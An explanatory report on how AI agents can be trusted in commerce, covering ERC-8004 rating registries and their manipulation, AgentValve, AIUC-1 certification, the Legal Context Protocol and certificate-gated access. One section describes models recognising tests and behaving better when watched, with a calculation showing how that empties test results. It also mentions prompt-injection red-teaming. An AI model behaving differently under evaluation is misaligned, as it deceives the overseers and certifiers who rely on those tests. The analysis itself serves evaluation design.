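If the travel company uses the model through another company's API, it can't supply a hash of the model. The credential can give the provider's version name, but the provider may change the model without changing the name. The issuer can then only make the credential expire after a few weeks and keep testing the agent with new bookings, ideally ones that neither the travel company nor the provider can distinguish from Alice's.

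## ERC-8004: whether public ratings can show that an agent is reliable

A hotel that can't test the travel agent could ask other hotels how their bookings with it went. ERC-8004 is a standard for publishing the answers where any agent can read them. It uses blockchains, which are public ledgers that can also run programs called smart contracts. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025, and the first contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. According to Singh (2026), the proposal came from people at MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase.

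Registrations grew quickly. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum and two cheaper chains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analysed 386,665 identities, possibly from more chains.

### What the three registries store

The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that belongs to a blockchain account. The owner can sell the token. Clients rate agents in the Reputation Registry. The Validation Registry is for the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

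Every entry on a blockchain costs a fee, so the contracts store only short records and link to longer files elsewhere:

| Registry | On the blockchain | In a file elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, owner and payment account; a link to the file | Name, description and addresses of its services, such as an Agent Card |
| Reputation | A number, up to two labels for what it measures, who gave it, and whether they have withdrawn it | The task, the date and perhaps proof of payment |
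| Validation | The validator, the result, and a hash of the work | The agent's inputs and outputs, and the validator's evidence |

This saves fees, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) notes that it also makes the records hard to analyse. The ledger protects the entries from tampering, but they can still be false. A later draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, written before the launch, says the standard can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities are "functional and non-malicious".

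Suppose Alice's travel agent finds Hotel Aurora's agent in the Identity Registry and needs to check how its bookings usually go. It sends the Reputation Registry the hotel agent's number, a list of reviewers whose ratings should count, and a label such as "reliability". The registry returns the number of ratings and their average. Almost anyone could have given those ratings, because the registry rejects only reviews from the agent's owner and approved operators. A reviewer needs only a wallet, meaning a key pair with an account on the blockchain, according to Quicknode, which runs a website for browsing the registries.

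Both drafts expected an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it, and the later one limited ratings to between 0 and 100. The contracts that went live have neither rule. Authorisation would have kept strangers from giving the hotel bad ratings, but the hotel could have refused to authorise guests who seemed likely to complain. It could also have authorised guests it had invented, as the later draft acknowledges.

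### Most registered agents offer no service

Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. Xiong and colleagues call these services "live" in their abstract, but the figures include any listed service, whether or not anything responds at its address. More than half of Ethereum's agents had no link to a file. On BSC, where most agents did have a valid file, tens of thousands shared the same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation".

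A separate count posted on an Ethereum research forum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that about 95% of roughly 34,000 agents had no recorded clients.

Some of this is harmless, since a company may reserve an identity for an agent it hasn't built yet, and a platform may register agents for its customers. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. The ledger doesn't show how many people control those addresses, but there may be far fewer people than addresses, given Moltbook's average of 88 agents per owner.

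### What a usable score requires

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before an agent can rely on it:

1. The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A small number of dishonest reviewers cannot move the average as far as they like.
3. Each rating follows a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent.
4. Manipulating the average costs more than it can earn.

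They conclude that the registry, as deployed, meets none of them.

The standard's design fails the first condition because it lets developers record star ratings, uptime percentages, response times and revenue in dollars in the same field. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were revenue figures. Labels are supposed to separate these measures, but nobody defines what each label means. The 19 Ethereum ratings labelled "review" had a median of 4, yet a quarter of them were 86 or higher, so some reviewers apparently scored out of 5 and others out of 100. If one guest gives Hotel Aurora 5 out of 5 and another gives it 95 out of 100, its average is 50, even though both guests rated it highly.

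The evidence that reviewers had actually dealt with the agents they rated is almost as weak. Depending on the chain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings came with neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Reviewers could have paid without saying so, so Xiong and colleagues searched Base for payments in USDC, a digital dollar, made with the type of transfer used by x402, a protocol through which agents pay for web services. Only 6.2% of the reviewers had sent such a payment during the study period.

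The other 93.8% may still have used the agents they rated. They could have paid by card or on another blockchain, or used a free service. If Alice paid for her room by card and her agent then rated the hotel on Base, that rating would also count as unsupported.

Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, and the agents' scores on one chain were uncorrelated with their scores on the other. If both sets of scores measured reliability, agents that did well on one chain should have tended to do well on the other.

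### How one rating can change the average

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*. They add up to *nm*, so one more rating, *x*, makes the mean (*nm* + *x*)/(*n* + 1). To reach a target *t*, an attacker sets this equal to *t* and solves for *x*:

*x* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

An attacker can raise an agent's mean rating from 60 to 90 with a single rating. If the agent has four ratings with a mean of 60, they add up to 240. Five ratings with a mean of 90 add up to 450, so the attacker needs to submit a rating of 210. The contract accepts it because it allows values up to 10³⁸. An attacker can also lower a mean this way. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to zero.

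A cap at 100 would stop this but not the slower version of the attack. After *k* perfect ratings, the mean is (*nm* + 100*k*)/(*n* + *k*), which reaches *t* when

*k* ≥ *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*)

In the example, *k* is 4 × 30/10, or 12. The median cost of submitting a rating on Base was $0.0027, so 12 ratings would cost about 3 cents. Xiong and colleagues applied the cap to the real scores that appeared to use a 100-point scale. On each chain, the median agent needed one more perfect rating to reach 90.

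They recommend a median or a trimmed mean instead of a plain average. A median ignores a single absurd value, but it would make this attack easier. Five perfect ratings would outnumber the four honest ones and make the median 100, whereas it took twelve to raise the capped mean to 90. A large number of honest ratings gives more protection, but still not much at these prices. An attacker would need 3,000 perfect ratings, costing about $8, to raise the mean of an agent with 1,000 ratings from 60 to 90.

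For the fourth condition, Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of a rating with the payments agents had received. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median total received was $0.70, 259 times the cost of one rating. This shows that manipulation is cheap but not that it is profitable, because an agent's past income is a poor measure of what an attacker could gain. The study also did not establish that anyone had lost money because of a manipulated score.

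### Who wrote the ratings

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing who funded their wallets. A new wallet usually can't submit a rating until someone sends it coins to pay the fee. The researchers identified the account that first funded each reviewer, then the account that first funded that one, and so on, and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same account.

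| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared funder is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that reviewers are connected. If three unrelated hotels buy coins from the same exchange, the exchange's account may be the first funder of all three. A platform that pays its users' fees creates the same pattern. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but they describe no similar step for exchanges. They call the groups "candidate" campaigns and do not estimate how many independent reviewers the method flags by mistake.

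One of Xiong and colleagues' results suggests that such mistakes could be common. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. They take this to mean that the proofs are worthless, because the registry doesn't check them. But most of these proofs pointed to real payments. The proofs for 669 ratings included a payment number, and in 668 of those cases the money had gone to the same escrow account, which holds a client's payment until an agent has done the job. Either operators were paying their own agents, or the method flagged some genuine customers.

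The reviewers' behaviour is better evidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, a route the flagging method doesn't cover. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. On BSC, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. These were about three quarters of the chain's ratings, and most of the scores were exactly 70.

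Independent guests don't behave like this, but coordination isn't always fraud. A company that tests agents automatically from 20 wallets might leave a similar trail, and 70 is a strangely low score for someone promoting their own agent. On BSC, the flagged ratings lowered the typical score by about 9 points among agents that also had other ratings. On Ethereum they raised it by 11 points, and by about 16 for agents that offered a service, which looks more like promotion. The motive matters less to the travel agent than the number of independent opinions, because the average counts one operator's 20 wallets as 20 separate opinions.

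### Why false identities are hard to exclude

The problem is much older than AI agents. Douceur (2002) named it in *The Sybil Attack*. He asked how a member of a network could tell, from messages alone, whether two identities belonged to different parties. The member could make every identity solve a hard puzzle at the same time, but an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member could still pass as ten members. If the puzzles came at different times, one machine could pass as any number. Existing members could vouch for new ones, but an attacker with enough accepted identities could use them to vouch for more. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

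An attacker can also use false identities one after another. A fraudulent hotel could take deposits until its ratings collapse, then register under a new name. Guests cannot tell such a hotel from an honest newcomer, so if they treated newcomers well, every cheat would re-register. Friedman and Resnick's model in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) shows that cooperation can survive if newcomers, including honest ones, "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built up a record, and that no other arrangement can do much better.

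Roughly speaking, the dues have to cost at least as much as a cheat could gain under one name. If a fake hotel can collect 2,000 euros in deposits before anyone notices, an honest new hotel may have to give up about 2,000 euros, perhaps in discounts, before guests trust it with that much. Friedman and Resnick considered two alternatives. One is an entry fee, which would let guests trust newcomers straight away but would shut out hotels that couldn't afford it. The other is an authority that gives each participant a single permanent pseudonym, using cryptography to avoid learning who uses which. The authority would still have to tell the participants apart.

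Under ERC-8004, a cheat can also escape a bad record by buying the identity of an agent with good ratings, because an agent's token can be sold and its ratings stay with its number. The ledger shows the sale, so a careful travel agent could ignore earlier ratings. Old ratings can be just as irrelevant when the same owner replaces the agent's model, but the ledger doesn't show that change.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, studied which formulas can resist false identities. They represented a network as participants connected by links of trust, and called a formula symmetric if it uses only the pattern of links and gives no participant a special position. They proved that no useful symmetric formula is safe, because an attacker can copy the whole network using false identities. The attacker's copy of the best hotel then has the same pattern of links as the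 original, so it must get the same score. An average or median over all reviewers is symmetric, so neither a cap nor a better average can solve the problem.

A formula can avoid this result by measuring trust from one participant's point of view. Suppose the travel agent counts only trust that reaches a hotel through a chain of links starting with itself. An attacker can still copy the network, but the copy gets no trust unless someone in the chain links to it. Cheng and Friedman showed that several such formulas stop an attacker from raising its own score with false identities. Some still let it improve its rank. If part of a rival's trust comes through the attacker, the attacker can drop that link and overtake the rival. A formula that counts only the strongest chain also prevents this, because a rival whose strongest chain runs through the attacker can't have scored higher than the attacker.

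### Choosing whose ratings to count

ERC-8004's contract requires the caller to name the reviewers whose ratings it wants to include, because the designers did not intend agents to rely on an average of everyone's ratings. *Docs.rs' erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation of a software library for the registries, explains that this requirement is meant to prevent Sybil and spam attacks. If the travel agent counts only five reviewers it trusts, an attacker can create a million guests without changing the result. The rating of 210 affects the result only if the caller's list includes the attacker's wallet.

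Cheng and Friedman's result supports this approach, since the caller starts from its own point of view. But a developer can ask the registry for every reviewer of an agent and pass the whole list back, and the contract will accept it. If the caller instead uses a short list of reviewers it trusts, they have probably never dealt with the agent in question. Ethereum's reviewers had each rated 2.5 agents on average, so five typical reviewers would cover about a dozen of the chain's 32,343 agents.

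The later draft expected companies to fill this gap by judging the reviewers. Quicknode's website already gives each agent a score that combines feedback, validation, Sybil resistance and reliability. Quicknode warns that another service could weight the same data differently and get a different score. Xiong and colleagues think the standard relies on reputation systems for reviewers that do not exist yet. If such systems appear, an agent that uses one will be trusting the company that runs it, much as a hotel trusts the issuer of a credential.

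Xiong and colleagues also recommend requiring each rating to refer to a real payment or task. This would stop the cheapest attacks, but a hotel that controls an invented guest can pay itself 340 euros for a room and lose only the fees. They suggest limiting the combined influence of wallets that share a funder. That would make the attack more expensive, but it would also reduce the influence of some honest reviewers who bought their coins from the same exchange.

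### Limiting losses instead of scoring agents

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies the idea of trust from one participant's point of view to payments. Its system limits how much money honest agents can have at risk with dishonest ones at any moment, instead of producing a score.

Each link in AgentValve has a capacity, which is the most one agent is willing to risk with another. Suppose the travel agent has a link of 500 euros to a tour operator, which has a link of 200 euros to the dishonest Hotel Miramar. Miramar registers 10,000 fake hotels and gives each one a link of a million euros. The travel agent can still risk no more than 200 euros on all of them together, because every route to a fake hotel goes through the tour operator's link to Miramar.

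A payment of 150 euros to one of the fake hotels would go as follows:

1. A program outside the blockchain finds a route from the travel agent to the hotel. A payment can also be split over several routes.
2. A smart contract checks that every link on the route has at least 150 euros of free capacity. It then pays the hotel and reserves 150 euros on each link. The tour operator's link to Miramar has 50 euros left, so a payment of 100 euros to another fake hotel would fail.
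3. The travel agent reports how the purchase went. After a good report, the contract frees the reserved capacity and adds a direct link of 150 euros from the travel agent to the hotel. A neutral report only frees the capacity. A bad report removes it for good.
4. If the travel agent hasn't reported by a deadline, anyone can ask the contract to treat its silence as a neutral report.

The tour operator doesn't pay anything if the hotel cheats, but its recommendation becomes worth less.

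Dishonest buyers could abuse the bad reports to destroy links between honest agents. They can reach those links only through their own link to an honest agent, which they get by making a real payment to that agent. The contract also limits a route to at most *H* links, so each euro an attacker pays to honest agents lets it destroy at most *H* − 1 euros of capacity between them. With a limit of ten links, an attacker could destroy up to nine euros of capacity for every euro spent, so the attack is limited but may still be attractive.

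In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the money at risk stayed within the fixed limit. Two simple alternatives, which had no defence against false identities, put up to 10,000 times as much at risk. They let agents spend more on sellers with more positive ratings or a higher volume of sales. This result follows almost directly from the design, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

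The number of honest payments the system would allow is a more informative measure. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and sampled 100 payments. Even with the most generous limits on routes, only 50 succeeded. Another 44 were impossible because the links could not carry the money, and the remaining 6 failed because of the route limits. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six links each, all 100 payments succeeded. AgentValve could work well in a market where agents already have many links to each other, but today it would block payments from many honest strangers.

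The researchers estimate that a payment over a single link would cost about $0.04 to $0.21 in fees on Ethereum. That fee is small for a hotel booking, but too high for an agent that sells weather reports for a cent each, because it exceeds the price of the report.

New hotels also have to pay under AgentValve. The system starts with a set of agents, called TrustRoots, that it assumes to be honest. A hotel with no links can pay a non-refundable fee to get a link of the same value from one of them. A fake hotel gains nothing by paying 300 euros for the chance to steal 300. An honest hotel has to pay as well, but it can start with a smaller fee and earn more capacity through good reports. Somebody also has to choose the TrustRoots, so AgentValve still depends on the authority that Douceur thought necessary.

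Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies at any one moment and doesn't cap total losses over time. This is a serious weakness for hotel bookings. If Alice pays in May for a room in September, the deadline for her agent's report may pass long before she discovers that the hotel doesn't exist. Once the deadline passes, the contract frees the capacity, and Miramar can take another 200 euros from someone else. A later deadline would prevent this, but it would tie up the capacity of honest hotels for months.

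### Checks by independent validators

Even an honest client may not know whether an agent did its job properly. Someone who buys a medical analysis from an agent, for example, usually can't tell if it is wrong. The Validation Registry is meant for such cases. In the later draft, the agent's owner picks a validator and supplies the agent's inputs and outputs, along with a hash of them. The validator might repeat the work with its own money at stake, check a zero-knowledge proof, or rely on hardware attestation. It then records a result between 0 and 100.

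This part of the standard does not seem to be in use yet. *Base's ERC-8004 Agent Registry* page lists only identity and reputation contracts. Xiong and colleagues found no validation contract operating on the three chains they studied up to 13 May 2026, and describe its deployment as pending. In April, Quicknode listed a third contract, presumably the Validation Registry, on several test networks, but it is unclear whether anyone has since deployed it on a main network.

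If someone validates an agent, relying parties will have to look closely at who did it, because the agent's owner may be able to choose a friend as the validator. *ERC-8294*, a draft extension, points out that a single validator can also be bribed or hacked, and proposes using a network of independent validators instead. But if anyone with a wallet can join that network, one party could use false identities to run most of the validators, so the network would need its own defence against this.

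## Standards for how agents behave, and what a certificate can establish

Suppose the travel agent reserves rooms at six hotels while Alice makes up her mind, then cancels five of the reservations an hour before the deadline. The five hotels can give it bad ratings, but they can't say it broke a rule, because their terms allowed the cancellations. If hotels want better conduct from agents, somebody has to define it in writing before the booking.

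A norm is an expectation about conduct, such as "don't hold rooms you don't need". Turning it into a behavioural standard requires a rule precise enough to test, a tester, a record of what the agent did, and a consequence for breaking the rule. A limit of two held rooms per guest per night would work as a rule because an auditor can count the rooms in the travel agent's log, whereas nobody can test what an agent "needs".

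Here are five norms for hotel bookings, with invented rules:

| Norm | Testable rule | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within scope | The travel agent uses only the tools and budget that Alice approved | Offer it a better room above the budget | Software blocks the payment |
| Disclose being an agent | It identifies itself in its first message and never denies being an AI | Ask it in several different ways | The hotel ends the conversation |
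| Honour quoted terms | The hotel's agent charges the quoted price until the quote expires | Accept a quote in its last minute | The hotel refunds the difference |
| Keep a log | Each agent records every tool call, with its time and result | Compare the two agents' logs | The issuer suspends the certificate |
| Stop when told | The travel agent starts nothing new after Alice tells it to stop | Give the order halfway through a booking | The travel company pays for later bookings |

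Amazon and Perplexity are in a dispute over whether AI agents must identify themselves as agents. A standard would add a way to check that agents do so.

Rules like these need a lot of detail. If the travel agent stops after paying for a room but before it receives the confirmation, Alice has paid for a room she can't prove she booked. The rule should therefore let the agent finish or cancel a payment in progress, and the tester has to give the order to stop at several moments. A precise rule can also be easier to get around. An agent allowed to hold only two rooms can ask a second agent to hold two more.

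### Rules for earlier software agents

From the 1990s, long before language models, computer scientists described norms for software agents as obligations, permissions and prohibitions, in logical notations that a program could check. Researchers in Barcelona built "electronic institutions", and modelled an early one on a Spanish fish auction. A bidding agent communicated with the auctioneer only through a program called a governor, which passed on the messages that the rules allowed at that stage and blocked the rest, such as a bid made after a round had ended. Other systems let agents break the rules, then fined or excluded those that did.

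A governor can work without access to an agent's reasoning, which makes the idea attractive today. But these systems generally assumed that one designer wrote the rules, that every important act was a message with a fixed meaning, and that all messages went through the institution. The travel agent writes ordinary English and can book through another website. A governor could reject a payment of 450 euros, but it couldn't detect that "my client is a pensioner" was a lie.

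Software that sits between an agent's model and its tools can enforce some standards of behaviour. It checks each tool call against a set of written rules, sometimes called a behavioural contract, and blocks any call that breaks one. This reliably enforces limits on tools, amounts and times, because ordinary code applies the rules regardless of what the model writes. Honesty is harder to enforce this way, because a person or another system has to judge what the agent's words mean.

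### AIUC-1 and its tests

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents with insurance attached. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. The company took the idea from older industries. Fortune (2025) recounts that the testing company UL grew out of the insurance industry to check electric appliances, and that car insurers developed crash tests. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told the magazine.

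AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. An applicant first closes the gaps in its own controls. AIUC then attacks the agent in production, for example with prompt injections and attempts to make it leak data or misuse its tools, according to the auditing firm Schellman. An accredited auditor checks the applicant's evidence that it follows the controls. Schellman was the first such auditor, and BSI, the British standards body, now does these audits too, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.

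The audit takes place once a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists tests for deception, high-risk advice and outputs outside the agent's purpose among those due at least every three months. The disclosure check is due only every 12 months, according to an unofficial copy of the control, myctrl.tools' *Implement AI disclosure mechanisms*. Typical evidence is a screenshot of a notice such as "You're chatting with AI", or a transcript of the agent's answer to "Are you AI?" A screenshot of a notice is weak evidence that the agent will answer honestly an hour into a negotiation. The control is also about informing users, so it may not cover what an agent tells another company's agent.

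AIUC gives a fuller example in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The risk is that a bank's agent pays a refund it had no authority to pay. The example has most of the elements of a behavioural standard:

| Element | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| Rule | The agent uses only approved tools, within its authority and transaction limits |
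| Safeguards | Software that restricts the tools; limits on the rate or size of transactions; optionally, human approval for sensitive actions |
| Record | A log of every tool call |
| Test | An assessor tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its scope |
| Consequence | The bank reads the findings and decides whether to use the agent |

A bank with a risk department can read an assessor's report and weigh the findings, but the hotel's agent has a second or two and would probably see only that the travel agent holds a certificate. AIUC itself warns that a certificate doesn't guarantee safety and can't replace the buyer's own judgement.

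The same document sensibly recommends logging inputs, tool calls, permissions, human approvals and results. It also recommends treating the model's own account of its reasoning as unverified, because the steps a model displays may not be the ones it took. If the travel agent books the wrong hotel, a record of the page it had just read will help an investigator more than its explanation that Hotel Miramar seemed the safest choice.

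Companies can get the certificate quickly. According to AiNews, ElevenLabs, which sells software for voice agents, says that agents built on its platform may already meet up to 75% of the requirements. It also says that one agent that answers questions about property was certified in four weeks. This is plausible if the platform supplies most of the safeguards, but many certified agents may then share any weakness in the platform.

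### Who checks the checker

Zeltser, a security executive who writes about compliance certificates, points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The applicant decides which agent to have certified, and with which tools. Hotel Aurora's software company could have the agent that answers questions about breakfast certified and leave out the one that takes payments. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

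The applicant also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Schellman says no conflict of interest affects its findings because it only assesses and doesn't advise. That deals with one kind of conflict, but an auditor known for failing applicants may still lose business to other auditors.

Critics are more concerned about AIUC itself, which writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

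AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. That incentive is strong if a company pays the claims itself, but much weaker if it sells policies on behalf of another insurer. A published record of how often certified agents cause losses, compared with similar uncertified ones, would be better evidence than either side's reasoning about incentives.

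### The Legal Context Protocol

While a certificate describes an agent before it does business with anyone, the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) helps two agents prove what they agreed and find out where to take a dispute. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private dispute resolution, launched it on 24 June 2026 with Integra Ledger, a blockchain company. Google and IBM are among the founding contributors.

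A seller places a small file called `legal-context.json` at a fixed path on its website. The only field it must contain is the address of its terms. The Legal Context Protocol defines four levels, and a seller can choose one to suit the size of the deal:

| Level | What the seller adds | What the parties can show afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The address of its terms | Only what is in their own saved copies |
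| 2 | A hash of the terms | Which terms the seller offered |
| 3 | A requirement that the buyer sign | That the buyer accepted those terms, and when |
| 4 | A dispute process, with links for returns or other services | Where to take a complaint |

The worked example in Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A* follows a company's purchasing agent as it buys from an online service. The largest purchase is a commitment to spend $25,000 over a year. With all four levels in place, it would go like this:

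1. The agent fetches the seller's file. It contains the address and hash of the terms, says that the seller requires a signature, and names the AAA's commercial arbitration rules, with New York as the jurisdiction.
2. The agent downloads the terms, hashes them and checks that the two hashes match.
3. It compares the file with its own company's policy, which lists acceptable jurisdictions and arbitration rules. The policy also requires a returns process and a legal contact.
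4. The policy lets the agent sign alone only below $10,000. It therefore passes the purchase to a person, who reads the terms and approves.
5. The agent signs a record that contains the hash, the details of the purchase and the time.
6. The seller checks the signature and returns a receipt with the hash, the signature and its own confirmation. Both sides keep copies.

According to Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, LCP recommends that the seller include the hash in the offer, so that the agent can check the terms just before paying and stop if they have changed. A hash that first appeared on the receipt would come too late for this check. If Hotel Aurora did the same with its cancellation terms, it could not later claim that free cancellation had ended a day earlier.

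The hash doesn't show that the travel agent understood the terms. It would match even if the agent had overlooked a 200-euro cleaning fee on page nine. It also doesn't show that Alice let the agent accept the terms. Four Pillars explains that this evidence would have to come from another protocol, such as AP2.

### A dispute over a scanner

Agent Legal Context's *In Practice*, which accompanied an earlier draft of the protocol, follows an invented dispute from purchase to award. A hospital group's agent negotiates with a German manufacturer for a Model 7500 MRI scanner and gets the price down from $189,500 to $185,000. It checks the hash of the terms, signs them on behalf of the hospital's head of procurement and pays. Seven weeks later a Model 5000 arrives, a weaker machine worth $95,000. The manufacturer says it shipped what the hospital ordered, but its own records list the item only as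 "MRI Scanner".

The terms name the rules of the American Arbitration Association, so the hospital files a complaint there. It submits the signed terms, the records of six exchanges between the agents, and the manufacturer's signed checkout, which specifies a Model 7500 at $185,000. The arbitrator orders the manufacturer either to deliver the right scanner within 45 days or to refund the price and pay $15,000 in damages. The New York Convention, a treaty, lets the hospital enforce the award in more than 170 countries, including Germany. The draft estimates that a cross-border lawsuit would have taken one to two years and cost $50,000 to $200,000.

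The scenario assumes a convenient set of facts. It treats the signed checkout as the most important piece of evidence, but that document comes from the purchase, not from LCP's file of terms. A shop that uses AP2, Google's payment protocol, signs a similar checkout anyway. The hash of the terms would not have helped much by itself, because the two sides disagreed about the scanner model, not the terms. Nobody disputed what was in the crate, either. If Alice pays for a sea view and gets a view of the car park, the signed records show what she booked, but she still needs other evidence, such as a photograph, to show what she got. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for handling such disputes, makes the general point that valid cryptographic proof of a transaction doesn't show that anyone fulfilled the contract.

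Arbitration also makes little sense for a room that costs 340 euros. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* acknowledges this. For numerous small sales, it suggests checking delivery before the payment goes through, and it recommends escrow mainly for valuable deals. Escrow would suit Alice too if it were cheap enough, because a hotel that doesn't exist would never receive her payment.

LCP leaves the choice of remedy to the parties. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* says the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable" and claims only that it makes the agreement provable. That claim is modest and believable. The AAA gains if more contracts name its rules, but the file can name any other arbitration body.

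It is less certain that sellers will publish the file. Four Pillars notes that nothing compels them to, and that they would take on the burden now and benefit only in a rare dispute. It also notes that OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which run large protocols for purchases by agents, are not founding contributors. These companies could build the same functions into their own systems. Four Pillars thinks the AAA could win sellers over by showing that these records carry legal force in a real dispute. The Four Pillars author may hold assets connected with the projects discussed.

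### A certificate as a condition of access

A behavioural certificate has more force if an agent needs one to gain access. The Box Commons, a trade association still in formation, proposed this requirement to the US standards agency NIST in March 2026, when NIST was asking how organisations should identify and authorise agents. Existing standards can establish who an agent is and what it may access, but the Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argues that an agent can pass all those checks and still cause harm through its behaviour.

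Under the proposal, an agent seeking access to something sensitive, such as patients' records, would present its usual credentials and a verifiable credential in which an independent auditor vouches for its behaviour. The server would check both before issuing an access token. An agent with a strong certificate could work with fewer human approvals, while one with an expired certificate could work only under supervision or in an isolated test system. If the agent caused an incident, the certifier would revoke the certificate, the server would immediately cut off the agent's access, and the insurer would be notified.

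The certificate would apply to a single configuration of model version, system prompt, tools and safety controls. Changing any of these should require a new identification and possibly a new certification. The Box Commons also proposes that access depend on what data the agent can combine. If an agent certified to analyse accounts also gained access to customers' messages, it would have to stop until somebody had assessed it for both.

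For a hotel, this arrangement is more useful than a badge on a website, because the agent loses its access when the certificate lapses. But its value depends on the assessment, which the Box Commons was still developing. The comment reports no trial in which certified agents behaved better than others. The organisation also hopes to set the standards for these certificates, so it would benefit if NIST adopted the idea. If servers started to require a certificate before anyone had shown that the tests predicted conduct, agents that tested well would get access to patients' records even if they were unsafe.

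### Behaviour in a test and behaviour afterwards

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that their models sometimes remark during a test that they are probably being tested. This can distort the result even if the model isn't planning to deceive anyone. For example, a test booking may involve a guest called John Smith and a hotel with no reviews, and a model may handle an obvious test differently from a real purchase.

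A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a fraction *v* of real bookings, recognises a fraction *r* of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The tester then sees a failure rate of

(1 − *r*) × *v*

If the agent breaks the rule in 10% of real bookings, but recognises 90% of the tests and follows the rule in those, it fails 1% of the tests. Its chance of passing 59 in a row is 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%. Without recognition it would be 0.9⁵⁹, or about 0.2%. A run of 59 passes, which in theory rules out failure rates of 5% or more, would then be nearly worthless as evidence. More tests of the same kind would make the tester more confident in the wrong figure.

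Testers can respond by making tests harder to recognise. AIUC's tests in production are a step in this direction, and hotels could test agents the way mystery guests already test their staff, with real bookings, real payments and ordinary names. Testers can also monitor real bookings, which removes the difference between test and use. If every tool call is logged and an auditor samples the log each week, the agent gains nothing by behaving well only when it recognises a test.

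Monitoring usually finds damage only after it has happened. The Box Commons says that about 97% of the 230 control objectives in a US Treasury framework for AI in finance rely on detecting problems and responding to them, and argues that an agent working at machine speed will have acted before anyone responds. That delay hardly matters when an agent books a refundable room, but it does when the agent makes a bank transfer, so the bank should also block transfers above a limit.

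### Changes after the certificate

A certificate can also become outdated because the agent has changed. If the travel company earned its certificate with one model and then switched to another, the old test results would be a poor basis for trusting the new agent, even if the new model were more capable. An agent's conduct can change even without an update. The Box Commons calls this behavioural drift and attributes it to what an agent learns after release or to patterns in its interactions. It therefore proposes that every certificate expire unless the agent passes a new assessment.

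AIUC lists changes that should lead to a reassessment, including a new model, prompt, tool, permission, memory system or transaction limit. It prefers a targeted retest to a full one if the company can show which parts of the system are unaffected. The list also includes changes in the threats an agent faces. If somebody publishes a new prompt injection that fools the travel agent, the agent becomes less safe even though every hash of its software is the same.

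Short validity periods limit the damage from changes that nobody reports. If the travel agent makes 200 bookings a day and its company rewrites the prompt just after a quarterly test, about 18,000 bookings could go through before the next one. With monthly tests, it would be about 6,000. But each test costs money, which would burden a small company with one agent more than a large company. Where the agent's hardware supports it, automatic comparison of software hashes would detect the new prompt at the next booking, so periodic tests could be used to check for new threats.

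### Safe agents that interact badly

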